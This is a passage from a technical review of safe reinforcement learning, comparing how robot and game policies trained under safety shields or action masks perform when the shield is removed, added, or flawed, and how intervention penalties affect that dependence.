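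These tests show that a policy can train under a shield and then work without it on a real and fairly complicated machine, but they give little evidence of what the shield contributed. Yang and colleagues compared the policy with an ordinary one on the high steps, and did not train a humanoid with the shield alone or the safety reward alone. For the stairs, they also changed the reward for lifting the feet and added a penalty for the force on the swinging foot, either of which might help a robot that tends to trip.

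The method has since done less well in harder tasks. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* retests it with three training runs and 100 test episodes per run, with the shield removed for testing. A single robot with a full view of the scene and four obstacles collided in 0.3 percent of episodes when it controlled its velocity and in 4 percent when it controlled its acceleration. A robot that controls its acceleration cannot stop at once, so it has to start avoiding an obstacle earlier. When three robots controlled their acceleration among four obstacles, 67.3 percent of episodes had a collision.

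However, only 12.4 percent of the robots in that last test reached their goals. A policy that has barely learned the task may collide for many reasons, and the retest did not include a policy trained without a shield for comparison. The same researchers report that a standard off-policy learner, trained with the shield and no safety reward, collided in 98 percent of episodes once the shield was removed.

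### The first systematic study

The docking results discussed earlier come from a much larger experiment in 2022, in which Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, shield and training set-up. A seed fixes the random numbers that training uses, including those that set the network's starting weights. The tasks included docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions and balancing a pendulum within one radian (about 57 degrees) of upright.

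Backup switching and projection each come in two versions. One uses a formula for the safe set that the designer worked out in advance, and the other simulates what the backup controller would do from the current state. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for policies trained with PPO and without penalties.

| Task and shield | Trained with shield, tested with it | Trained with shield, tested without | Never shielded |
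|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, backup switching (simulation) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2D docking, backup switching (formula) | 85 | 83 | 47 |
| 2D docking, backup switching (simulation) | 92 | 34 | 27 |
| 2D docking, projection (formula) | 96 | 23 | 37 |
| 2D docking, projection (simulation) | 96 | 19 | 20 |
| 3D docking, backup switching (formula) | 60 | 55 | 23 |
| 3D docking, backup switching (simulation) | 50 | 44 | 27 |
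| 3D docking, projection (formula) | 68 | 54 | 28 |

The table leaves out one shield, a projection shield for 3D docking. That shield intervened on practically every step, and almost no policy could dock under it.

Hamilton and colleagues asked whether policies become dependent on the shield and answered "Sometimes", adding that training with one always carries that risk. When the shield was removed, success collapsed in three of the four 2D rows and fell by 14 points or less in every other row. In five of the seven docking rows, policies trained with a shield and tested without it docked more often than policies trained without one, though docking is not all that matters.

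But a craft can dock successfully after breaking the speed limit most of the way in. Without their shield, the shield-trained policies in the table were over the limit on 67 to 93 percent of steps, compared with 37 to 51 percent for policies that had never had one. These figures are average violations divided by average run length. The gap may only reflect shorter flights rather than harm from the shield, since the never-shielded policies took up to three times as long per run and both groups had about the same number of violations per run.

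Even the policies with the best unshielded result, 83 percent, weren't flying safely with or without the shield, though removing it did them little harm. Their average return was −22.5 with the shield on and −18.3 with it off. Only the penalty for speeding, among the rewards that Hamilton and colleagues list, could pull the average that low, and it counted in the tests but not in this training.

The pendulum task differs from docking because its reward already favours safety. The reward falls as the pendulum tilts, so the action with the highest reward is usually also safe, and by the end of training the PPO policies in the table triggered no interventions. In docking, the reward for getting closer conflicts with the speed limit.

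In one pendulum set-up, policies did learn to depend on the shield. When PPO stored the executed actions instead of the proposed ones, the policies lasted the full 200 steps with the shield but only 65 on average without it.

Hamilton and colleagues also tried penalising the policy each time the shield intervened. With this penalty, removing the formula-based projection shield in 2D lowered success only from 93 to 80 percent, but the policies then broke the speed limit about 153 times per run. Policies trained with no shield and a penalty for speeding broke it about once. This isn't strong evidence that training with the shield does harm, because the penalty was 0.001 per intervention but at least 0.1 per step of speeding. In 3D docking, the small intervention penalty was enough for policies to perform well without a shield. Those trained with the three shields in the table docked on 89 to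 93 percent of unshielded runs, with between one and six violations.

#### Seed, algorithm and kind of shield

Hamilton and colleagues write that it is "a matter of chance" which policies become dependent, meaning the random seed. They point to the large standard deviations in their results. For success rates this is weak evidence, because any set of runs with a 34 percent success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47, whether all ten policies dock a third of the time or three nearly always dock and the rest nearly never do. The spread in returns is better evidence. In the 2D backup-switching experiment it grew from 0.4 to 15 when the shield was turned off, so the unshielded runs differed widely, though some of that could be variation between runs of the same policy.

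Hamilton and colleagues also found dependence on the shield more often with PPO than with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. In 2D docking, however, SAC policies docked on fewer than 6 percent of runs even with the shield on, so removing it could not lower their success rate much. They note that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind.

They recommend the formula-based backup switching shield. They argue that because it intervenes only at the last moment, the policy does more of its own exploring and collects more varied data, while projection keeps correcting the policy near the limit. The 2D results fit this explanation fairly well, but in 3D, policies trained with either formula-based shield succeeded almost equally often without it.

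### Snake with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) used a two-player version of the game Snake. Each snake tries to eat all the apples of its own colour first, or to make the other snake crash into it. While the learner's snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the probability of a collision for each exit at the next crossing, assuming the snake plays as safely as possible afterwards. It then blocks the exits whose risk is above a threshold.

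The most demanding test by Könighofer and colleagues used rewards that encouraged the snake to cut off its opponent, which means getting close to it. An apple earned 10 points, a win 100 and a loss −100. Two of the four policies also trained with what they call an informed shield, which gives the learner −100 for every action it blocks, whether or not the learner would have picked that action. After 270,000 training steps, each policy played 1,000 games with a strict shield and 1,000 with none.

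| Training | Wins with the shield | Wins without |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 913 | 870 |
| Shield, blocks risks above 1% | 906 | 698 |
| Same shield, with penalty | 919 | 776 |
| Shield that blocks risks above 50%, with penalty | 925 | 741 |

This study covers all four combinations of training and testing with and without a shield. Turning the shield off in testing reduced the never-shielded policy's wins by 43 and those of the policy trained under the plain shield by 208, so about 165 of those 208 lost wins seem to come from training with the shield. With the shield on, the four policies performed almost equally well, so testing them only that way would have missed the problem.

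The penalties recovered only some of the loss. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that this is because a penalty for a blocked action falls on a move that could lead to a crash several steps later, rather than on the move that immediately causes it, which may make the danger harder to learn. They did not test this. The size of the penalty may also have been a problem, since the strict shield takes off the same 100 points for a 2 percent risk as for a certain crash, but a snake without the shield may have to choose the less dangerous of two risky exits.

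The results were similar for a more cautious snake that earned no reward for cutting off its opponent. Training without a shield again gave the fewest collisions in unshielded games, although the strict shield with a penalty came closer than the other two.

The difference could in principle be an accident of training, since Könighofer and colleagues report one finished policy per method. But they also paused training every 10,000 steps to play 1,000 games without a shield, and the policy trained without a shield learned to avoid collisions better than the others with both kinds of snake.

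### Removing an action mask

Programs that learn to play games often use an action mask. It works like the shields that list allowed actions, but it excludes moves that are impossible under the game's rules rather than moves that are dangerous. An impossible move usually only wastes a turn, so removing the mask after training shows how a policy's choices change without the filter, and crashes don't affect the results.

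In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) removed the shield from trained policies in a small strategy game where a worker has to gather resources. On each turn, the policy picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. Usually only two squares hold a unit that can take orders, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. The shield was a mask that kept the policy from picking any other square during training.

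With the mask, policies earned the full 40 points on every map. Removing it cut their scores to 33.5 points on the smallest map, 25.9 on the next, and about 17 on the two largest. On the 16-by-16 map, the unmasked policies chose a square with no usable unit about 165 times in a game of at most 200 turns, because they had learned what to do with a worker but not how to find one.

Policies trained without a mask did well only on the smallest map, where they earned 40 points with the best of three penalties for invalid moves and 30 with no penalty. On the other maps, none averaged more than 1 point. So a policy that had lost its mask did somewhat worse on the smallest map than one trained without a mask and with the best penalty, but far better on the other maps.

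Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. They trained policies on Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, of which 5 to 8 are usually possible at any moment. The best-performing network trained by masking alone scored 45.6 with the true mask and −0.9 without it, while a policy that had never had a mask scored 43.9. Two other network designs also fell to −0.9. In a much simpler corridor game, the score fell from about 1 to between 0.1 and 0.3.

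Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal representations. A masked learner never has to work out whether an action is possible, so training doesn't push the network to represent situations where it is possible differently from those where it isn't. The correlation between the network's internal activity in the two kinds of situation stayed at about 0.8 or above throughout masked training, but fell to about 0.4 when they also trained the network to predict which actions were possible. The policy scored 43.2 when it used those predictions in place of the true mask.

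The −0.9 figure needs some caution. Zabounidis and colleagues list it under results with predicted masks, but their text also describes it as the result of removing the mask. A policy trained by masking alone would have had no training in predicting masks, and if an untrained predictor was choosing which actions to block, the collapse would be weak evidence about the policy. The score is also suspicious because the game deducts 0.1 for each health point lost, so −0.9 is what a player gets for losing nine health points and achieving nothing. Huang and Ontañón's policies wasted most of their turns and still collected over 40 percent of the points.

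If the collapse is real, the length of training probably explains much of the disagreement about policies that never had a mask. Huang and Ontañón trained for 500,000 steps in the strategy game, while Zabounidis and colleagues trained for a billion in Craftax. Policies trained without a mask start badly, because a network that learns to avoid an action where it is useless also tends to avoid it where it would help. In Craftax, the chance that such a policy would go down a staircase while standing on one fell from 1 in 43 to less than 1 in 10,000 within the first 50 million steps. It stayed below 1 in 100 for over 100 million steps before recovering, which is far longer than the policies in the strategy game were trained.

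### What explains the failures?

A lack of crash experience can't fully explain why shielded policies fail once the shield is removed. In the navigation tests, neither of the two policies trained with the shield had collisions to learn from, yet one reached the goal in 38.7 percent of unshielded tests and the other in 92.7 percent. The difference was the safety reward. A policy can learn to avoid an obstacle it has never hit if the reward reflects how unsafe its proposed actions are. Similarly, the penalised policies in 3D docking kept almost entirely to a speed limit that the shield had enforced throughout training.

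A policy may also fail because it behaves sensibly in familiar states but soon drifts into unfamiliar ones. This surely happens sometimes, but none of these experimenters published the state-by-state record of proposed actions that would show how often. Policies can fail without leaving familiar states, too. In 2D docking, the formula-based projection shield was already correcting the policies trained under it on most steps, in states familiar from training. The strategy game shows this even more clearly. An order to an empty square changes nothing, so the policy remains in a familiar situation and may well give another useless order on the next turn.

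Poor tuning is a reasonable worry with all such comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues used the same settings and starting positions for every method, and Könighofer and colleagues gave all their learners the same network and number of training steps. The remaining problems mostly concern the penalties. In the navigation task, a larger collision penalty would probably have improved the ordinary policy more than the shielded one, which never incurred it, so the 13-point gap may well be an underestimate. In the docking task, the unequal penalties exaggerate the harm.

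The failures seem to extend beyond small, artificial tasks. In the strategy game, the policy did about 6 points worse without the mask on the smallest map and 23 points worse on the largest. Adding more robots to the navigation task made collisions much more common. The tests on the humanoid are encouraging, but that robot was trained with the safety reward, and nobody has published the result of removing the shield from one trained without that reward.

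Whether a policy that loses its shield does worse than one that never had a shield depends a good deal on what it could have learned alone. In Snake, an unshielded learner could discover the danger by crashing a few thousand times, and policies trained with a shield won 9 to 17 percentage points less often without it than policies trained unshielded. The navigation task shows the same pattern, and so does Craftax if its scores are what they appear to be. On the larger maps of the strategy game, and in most of the docking experiments without penalties, the learner made little or no progress alone, and a policy trained with a shield still did better after the shield was removed.

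Hamilton and colleagues give similar advice. They found that for a policy that will run without a shield, training without one and penalizing violations of the safety limits was consistently among the best methods. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a shield and penalizing the policy each time the shield intervenes.

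## Is leaning on the shield a problem if it is never removed?

Hamilton and colleagues' advice is for policies that will eventually run without a shield, but many never will. If the shield always stays on, the relevant measure is how well the policy and the shield perform together. In theory, training under a good enough shield doesn't reduce that performance.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, consider tasks in which certain states count as failures and the policy must avoid them with certainty, not just with high probability. They use the largest possible safe set and count an action as safe if it cannot lead out of that set. They call a shield perfect if it meets two conditions:

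- whatever the policy proposes, the executed action is safe;
- if the proposed action is already safe, the shield leaves it unchanged.

They prove that no training run under a perfect shield reaches a failure, and that an algorithm that converges on ordinary reinforcement-learning problems also converges on the shielded problem. They also prove that if a policy's return is within ε of the best possible under the shield, then the policy and shield together are within ε of the best return available to any policy that never fails.

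The result about returns rests on a comparison of two equations. Write φ(s, a) for the action that the shield executes when the policy proposes a in state s. Under the shield, the best achievable return satisfies

V(s) = best over all proposals a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

For an unshielded policy that may choose only safe actions, it satisfies

V(s) = best over safe actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

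Ten metres from the wall, the shielded car can propose any speed, but the shield turns every proposal into a speed between 0 and 5. The unshielded car picks a speed in that range directly, so both cars choose from the same executed speeds. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one solution, so the two cars' best returns are equal.

Oh and colleagues make the following assumptions:

- A perfect shield exists, and its rule never changes.
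- Every training run starts inside the safe set.
- The environment and the reward follow fixed rules, and the reward is bounded.
- The safe set is not empty, and it and the functions involved meet some technical conditions (the set is closed and the functions are measurable).

The convergence result also applies only to algorithms with their own convergence proof, and the conditions of that proof, such as trying every action often enough, must still hold under the shield. Training with large neural networks rarely comes with such a proof, and the learners that Markgraf and colleagues studied could get stuck on an unsafe proposal. Requiring certainty can also leave the safe set empty. If gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong, for example, there may be no state from which a drone is certain never to crash.

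Like Markgraf and colleagues' theorem, the guarantee covers only the actions that are executed, not the ones the policy proposes. This does no harm as long as the shield is perfect and stays on.

Oh and colleagues tested two imperfect substitutes on a simulated car. In one task the car drove to a goal among four pillars, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. One shield simulated up to 100 steps of a fallback controller and accepted a proposed action only if the car could still come to a stop. It allowed no violations during training. The other used a neural network to estimate safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than the unshielded learners committed. Policies trained under either shield received at least as much reward as those trained without one. The study gives no figures for how often the shields intervened.

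### Policies that adapt to their shield

*Turning Safety into Competence*, published in September 2026, extends the theorem to contests between two robots. If both robots have perfect shields and neither can do better by changing its strategy in the shielded game, then neither can do better by switching to another safe policy.

The test was a simulated game on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends, and each tries to reach the other's end first. A robot that falls, leaves the field or causes a collision loses at once. The researchers trained a shield against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy with this shield on and no penalty for its interventions.

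They compared the result with four ways of training a safe policy without a shield, and tested the policies from those four with the shield added after training. Each figure below is a percentage of games, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Wins, no shield | Wins, shield added | Safe games, no shield | Safe games, shield added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at first violation | 56.0 | 51.3 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
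| Penalty for violations | 52.8 | 53.5 | 75.9 | 89.2 |
| Budget for violations (CPO) | 37.6 | 40.5 | 65.3 | 84.3 |
| Budget with adjustable penalty | 37.2 | 44.6 | 69.1 | 91.5 |
| With the shield throughout | – | 76.5 | – | 90.0 |

Adding the shield made all four baselines safer but hardly changed how often they won. In a second game, where one robot attacked and the other defended, adding it cut the win rate of the policies whose training runs ended at the first violation from 68 percent to 46 percent and made them no safer. The policies trained with the shield won 77.5 percent of games. A policy can therefore perform worse when a shield is added after training, as well as when one is removed.

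According to *Turning Safety into Competence*, the shield intervened often because the baseline policies had never learned to work with it, and they played poorly as a result. The paper doesn't report an intervention rate for any policy. In trials of the attack-and-defence game against a human, the robot trained with the shield scored in seven of ten attacks, compared with five for the best baseline. Ten attacks are too few to conclude much from that gap.

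In *FAITH* (October 2026), Zhang, Singh and colleagues reported similar results with a neural network as the shield. The shield takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a corrected action. It is trained to make small corrections that a second network predicts to be safe. The policy trains through this shield using only the task reward.

Their largest test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which had to walk on command while keeping its whole body out of zones that stood for people. With the shield, it stayed out of the zones in 99.95 percent of runs and earned 97 percent of the return of an unshielded walking policy, which stayed out in 80 percent. In a harder version, where each run began with a push, the shielded humanoid stayed out in 85 percent of runs, compared with 22 percent for the unshielded policy, but its return was about a third lower. It sometimes let itself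 fall away from the zone, which the safety rule allowed.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a policy that runs with the shield but doesn't train through it. In a circling task like the one Oh and colleagues used, return fell from 19.2 to 9.0, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to 98.4 percent. They suggest that such a policy proposes more unsafe actions, which makes it harder to train a good shield. This remains a guess, because they didn't publish intervention rates either. If they're right, training through the shield made the policy's proposals safer, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

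### What a flawed shield lets through

Oh and colleagues recommend "the most permissive safety filter that is available", because a stricter one may reduce reward. A policy that makes full use of such a shield operates at the limit of what it allows, so there is no margin if the shield is slightly wrong.

If the car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared is 20 metres from a wall, a perfect shield allows it to travel at up to 17.9 metres per second. Suppose the policy always drives at the limit and relies on the shield to start braking at the last moment.

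- **Model error.** Worn tyres reduce the braking to 7.2 metres per second squared. The car hits the wall at 5.7 metres per second.
- **Sensor error.** The sensor gives the distance as 21 metres. The shield allows 18.3 metres per second, and the car hits the wall at 4.
- **Delay.** The brakes come on a tenth of a second late. The car travels another 1.8 metres first and hits the wall at just over 5 metres per second.
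- **A gap in the rules.** The shield checks for walls but not for cyclists, so it doesn't brake for a cyclist at all.

A car approaching the wall at 12 metres per second would stop more than nine metres short of it, even with the worn tyres, the wrong reading or the delay.

Flaws also cost more if the policy needs the shield more often. Suppose a shield misses 1 percent of unsafe proposals and every miss causes an accident:

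accidents = unsafe proposals × miss rate

If a shield catches 99 percent of unsafe proposals and every one it misses causes an accident, a careful policy that makes 10 unsafe proposals in 1,000 hours will have 0.1 accidents in that time, on average. A policy that makes 1,000 will have 10, as many as the careful policy would have without a shield. The hundredfold increase in unsafe proposals therefore cancels the shield's entire benefit.

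This assumes the miss rate is the same for both policies, which may understate the risk from the one that leans on the shield. A shield checks again at every step, so a policy with some margin may survive an isolated miss, while one at the limit may not. Two independent misses in a row would happen only once in 10,000 pairs of checks, but misses tend to cluster. For example, a camera blinded by low sun will miss the same obstacle at every step until the car turns.

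A shield with a wrong model can fail badly when the reward draws the policy towards danger. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simpler tasks, a point moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest 2 units away, so the best safe behaviour is to stay at the limit. They trained policies through a control barrier function that ignores the point's limited acceleration. The point stayed inside the limit in 99.95 percent of the runs that could be safe when the function's constant α was 0.5, and in none of them when α was 3. With α at 3, a point moving at a speed of 1 doesn't have to slow down until it is a third of a unit from the limit, but it needs half a unit to stop.

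Their learned shield could fail in the same way. When they cut the maximum weight on safety in its training to a quarter, the share of safe runs in this task fell from 100 percent to 0.01 percent. In the circling task, the same change reduced it only to 95.3 percent.

#### Errors in object positions

The effect of sensor error is clearest in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, November 2026), a study of robot arms. It used large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. In simulated tasks, a run counted as unsafe if, for example, the arm pushed an unrelated object more than 5 millimetres or pressed on something too hard.

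Before each movement, the shield tried out the policy's plan in an exact copy of the simulated scene. If the plan led to a violation, the shield compared 15 alternatives from the same policy and, if none was safe, also tried lifting the arm. For one policy, this raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 percentage points on the LIBERO-Spatial tasks and from 70.5 to 94 percent on the longer LIBERO-10 tasks. The shield changed the policy's plan at only 3.6 percent of decisions on LIBERO-Spatial and 4.9 percent on LIBERO-10.

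Bolla then shifted the object positions that the shield received. A median error of 3.18 millimetres removed 70 percent of the safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34 percent on LIBERO-10, although the LIBERO-10 figure is uncertain. Some of the loss came from objects that already appeared to have moved more than 5 millimetres, so the shield could not detect a new violation.

The median error was a poor predictor of how much of the safety gain was lost. A camera-based estimator with a median error of 0.56 millimetres on unrelated objects kept 6.5 percentage points less of the gain than random errors with about the same median, because it was occasionally far off. Errors also affected the choice of a replacement sooner than the detection of danger. In a separate test on saved decisions, with a median error of 2.35 millimetres, the shield could still recognise most dangerous plans, but its replacement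 was safe only 61 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with exact positions.

Delay would be another obstacle on a real arm, though it wasn't one in the simulation, which could pause until the shield chose a movement. When the shield predicted danger, that choice took five to eight seconds on average, while the arm carries out only a quarter of a second of motion per decision.

None of Bolla's policies had trained under the shield, so the study can't show whether such training makes a shield's errors more harmful. These policies needed the shield for fewer than one decision in twenty. Its errors would presumably do more harm to a policy that needed it for most decisions.

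#### Flaws that are present in training

A policy trained with a flawed shield can learn to work around the flaws. The shield in *Turning Safety into Competence* was a learned approximation, and robots trained with it still broke a safety rule in 10 percent of the symmetric games. The baselines, with the same shield added, did so in 8 to 16 percent. In the attack-and-defence game, the rates were 12 percent for robots trained with the shield and 23 to 31 percent for the baselines. Since a violation loses the game, the policy may have learned during training to avoid situations in which the shield fails.

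That leaves flaws that first appear in deployment, such as worn tyres or a dirty sensor. Zhang and colleagues ran their shielded policies on a real humanoid, but only as a demonstration. They collected no safety statistics from those runs and didn't measure the effects of sensor noise or delay.

### Intervention rates with and without shielded training

Few studies report how often the shield intervenes both for policies trained with it and for policies trained without it. This intervention rate is the nearest measure of risk compensation in a policy. Hamilton and colleagues include five such comparisons in their appendix, in addition to the two docking experiments already discussed. The table shows intervention rates for PPO policies flying with the shield on, calculated as average interventions divided by average run length and given as a percentage of steps. It again leaves out the 3D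 projection shield that intervened at practically every step.

| Task and shield | Trained without shield | Trained without shield, penalty for speeding | Trained with shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, backup switching (formula) | 60 | 0.1 | 69 |
| 2D docking, backup switching (simulation) | 30 | 0.1 | 28 |
| 2D docking, projection (formula) | 65 | 17 | 88 |
| 2D docking, projection (simulation) | 56 | 18 | 88 |
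| 3D docking, backup switching (formula) | 37 | 0 | 53 |
| 3D docking, backup switching (simulation) | 40 | 0 | 39 |
| 3D docking, projection (formula) | 50 | 9 | 77 |

Without a speeding penalty, policies trained with the shield needed it on a larger share of steps in five of the seven rows, and on about the same share in the other two. The gap was 23 to 32 points under projection. This is some evidence that these policies propose riskier actions, as we would expect from the late-braking example.

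Per run, however, policies trained with the shield needed fewer interventions than those trained without it in six of the seven rows, because their runs were shorter. Under the formula-based projection shield in 2D, for instance, they averaged 288 interventions in 327 steps, compared with 320 in 496 steps for policies trained without it. For the miss-rate calculation, the total per completed task matters more than the rate per step, and the shield-trained policies look slightly better on that measure.

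The results for SAC, an off-policy learner, avoid most of this ambiguity because its runs were nearly the same length with either kind of training. In six of the same seven comparisons, its policies needed more interventions after training with the shield, but the increase never exceeded five percentage points. Those policies rarely docked, so they aren't a good model of a working system.

The speeding penalty made a much larger difference than the shield. In the first row, policies trained with the shield needed it about 500 times as often per step as those trained with the penalty instead, so the hundredfold increase in the earlier calculation is plausible. But most of that difference also appears in policies that had neither the shield nor the penalty. The main risk may therefore be that designers drop safety from the reward because they have a shield. Zhang and colleagues do this deliberately,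 to keep the safety and task objectives from conflicting.

A decline in interventions during training doesn't rule out leaning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a policy that set the curvature of a drifting car's path. In three sample runs, the shield corrected the policy heavily at first and less as training went on. But most policies start with nearly random proposals and improve, and a policy trained for as long without a shield might have needed even fewer corrections.

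Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, measured how often policies check the state, which is comparable to a driver's attention. Their policies choose an action and how long to hold it before the next check. If the shield predicts that the system will tip too far in that time, it substitutes a backup action and the shortest interval.

Policies with the shield waited longer between checks than policies without it: 0.385 seconds instead of 0.266 for a pendulum, 0.308 instead of 0.167 for a cart balancing a pole, and 0.281 instead of 0.222 for a drone moving in a vertical plane. This resembles a driver looking at the road less often because the car has driver assistance. But the policies without a shield also had no penalty for interventions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the shield's effect. The unshielded policies also let the cart and the drone wander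 further from their targets, which suggests that they had learned the task less well rather than that they were more careful. With a more complex drone, the intervals were almost equal, at 0.302 seconds with the shield and 0.310 without.

The shield in these experiments rarely intervened under normal conditions. For the cart, it did so on about 0.04 percent of steps. Haroon and colleagues then made the system 30 percent lighter than the shield's model assumed. The policy checked the state more often and every run still ended safely, but the shield intervened on about one step in seven.

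## Which training methods produce policies that are safe without the shield?

If a policy never triggers its shield in any state it reaches, removing the shield changes nothing. Researchers have tried four main ways to train such policies: penalising interventions, gradually withdrawing the shield during training, training only on executed actions, and making the policy copy the shield in artificial dangerous states.

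### Penalising interventions

In the braking example, an obstacle appears on one run in ten. A penalty of 20 points per intervention makes late braking worth 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8 points, the same as early braking. Any larger penalty trains the car to brake early.

The break-even penalty depends on the road, though, and rises to 40 when only one run in twenty has an obstacle. With a penalty of 30, the car would still brake late there, even though late braking is worth only 4.5 points without the shield. The penalty that leads to the right choice on every road is 110, because a crash turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 100. A penalty of 1,000 would make the car too cautious, so that it braked early even when only one run in 200 had an obstacle, where late braking is worth about 9.5 points without the shield.

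A penalty for interventions is harder to set in practice, because shields also intervene when no crash would have followed and may intervene many times in a single incident. Hamilton and colleagues' penalty of 0.001 per intervention was enough in three-dimensional docking but not in two-dimensional docking.

#### Fixed and proportional penalties

A fixed penalty doesn't fully solve action aliasing. Ten metres from the wall, the shield cuts proposed speeds of 8, 12 and 20 to 5, and the penalty is the same for all three. The value of a proposal drops sharply just above 5 but is flat beyond that, so a deterministic policy that proposes 12 has no gradient to move it back towards 5.

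Many trainers therefore make the penalty proportional to the square of the correction:

penalty = w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With the weight w at 1, proposals of 8, 12 and 20 receive penalties of 9, 49 and 225 points, so a smaller violation is always better than a larger one. But the penalty is weak near the limit. It is only 0.01 points for a proposal of 5.1, so training does little to remove the last small violation.

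Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found that the squared penalty gave the best results in experiments with a small Crazyflie drone. Their shield plans several steps ahead with a model of the drone and makes the smallest change to the controller's action that keeps a safe plan available. A controller trained without the shield or any penalty for violations followed its path badly once they switched the shield on. One trained with the shield and the penalty flew more smoothly and followed the path better.

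Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues evaluated their controllers with the shield on, and they warn that a controller trained with the shield may come to depend on it. They expect that penalizing corrected actions will reduce this risk. An optimal policy would never propose an action that the shield corrects, because it could propose the shield's replacement itself and get the same result without the penalty. But they add that the penalty's weight affects what the policy learns in practice, and that the trained policy is not guaranteed to propose safe actions.

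The braking car needs a penalty above 20, although any penalty above zero should be enough by the argument about optimal policies. It needs the larger penalty because it chooses its braking point before it can observe the obstacle, which only the shield's sensor detects. It can't propose the shield's correction because it can't tell when one is due.

#### When an optimal policy stops triggering the shield

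In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) proved a version of this argument and found the condition it needs. Their shield estimates how much each proposed action would raise the risk of failure compared with a backup controller's action. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the backup controller takes over. For the learner, the run then ends with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so the learner also loses everything it could still have earned.

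Under these rules, if the shield allows at least one action in every state, an optimal policy never triggers it, however small the penalty. A policy that sometimes proposes a blocked action could earn more by choosing an allowed action in that state instead, because it would avoid the penalty and the run would continue, and later rewards cannot be negative.

Late braking violates the condition because, once the car is committed and the obstacle is there, the shield will intervene whatever the policy does next. Wagener and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which a policy can earn 1 point by stepping into a state where the shield blocks every action, or 0 by staying away. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a penalty of 1, stepping in is worth 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 points, so the optimal policy steps in. Without the shield, that policy always fails. A larger penalty would solve this case,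 but if the blocked state were 50 steps away, discounting would raise the necessary penalty to about 13, and a longer path would need a still larger one.

Wagener and colleagues also saw what looks like this problem in a simulated two-legged running robot, which had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. A simple shield that predicted the height only after the next action prevented every violation in training, but the finished policies were consistently unsafe without it. The researchers think this shield probably let the robot reach states with no allowed action left. A shield that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without it.

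Real training rarely finds an optimal policy, so they also prove a limit on how much safety a policy can lose with its shield:

failure probability without the shield ≤ failure probability with it + ε / penalty

Here ε is the gap between the policy's return and the best possible return in the penalised task, and the failure probabilities give early steps more weight. The result needs the same condition about allowed actions.

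Even a small shortfall in return can make the limit too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best return could be close to 100. If the penalty is 1, a policy whose return is only 0.5 below the best might still fail up to 50 percentage points more often without the shield. Raising the penalty to 10 would cut that to 5 percentage points if the shortfall stayed the same, but large penalties make learning noisier and may well increase the shortfall. The shortfall is also very hard to measure for a neural network because nobody knows the best possible return.

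#### Penalties in four tasks

Markgraf and colleagues tested squared penalties with four weights. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, hovering a simulated quadrotor, running a building's battery and heat pump, and steering a robot to a goal with an obstacle always in between. They used TD3, which trains deterministic policies, and A2C, which trains policies that choose actions partly at random.

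The table gives the average number of interventions per test run when the shield was part of the environment.

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pendulum, A2C | 170 | 1 | 0.5 | 51 | 39 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | 194 | 170 | 64 | 66 | 46 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | 200 | 162 | 98 | 64 | 80 |
| Building, TD3 | 17 | 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
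| Building, A2C | 17 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Navigation, TD3 | 84 | 86 | 80 | 94 | 97 |
| Navigation, A2C | 57 | 66 | 97 | 100 | 100 |

For the quadrotor, where the safest position also has the highest reward, the penalty reduced interventions and improved the return. In the building task with TD3, interventions disappeared at the higher penalty weights, but the average return fell from −16 to about −21 at the highest weight. The TD3 pendulum policies almost never triggered the shield even without the penalty, yet their return still fell from −12 to −45 at the highest weight.

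In the navigation task, penalties mostly made things worse. With A2C, interventions rose from 57 to 100 per run and the return fell from −19 to −56. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the poor results to a conflict between task and safety, since the shortest route runs right along the obstacles. That doesn't explain why interventions rose. Perhaps the policies no longer got past the obstacle and spent the whole run pushing slightly against the safety limit. A squared penalty is close to zero for such small corrections, but each one still counts as an intervention.

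A different form of penalty did better there. When the shield is the last layer of the policy, the trainer can add the squared correction directly to the training loss. This penalises each proposed action only for its own correction, whereas a penalty in the reward also lowers the value estimates of earlier states, which can make a whole route unattractive. With TD3 in the navigation task, adding the correction to the loss roughly halved interventions, from 82 to between 40 and 44, and raised the return from −51 to as high as −26.

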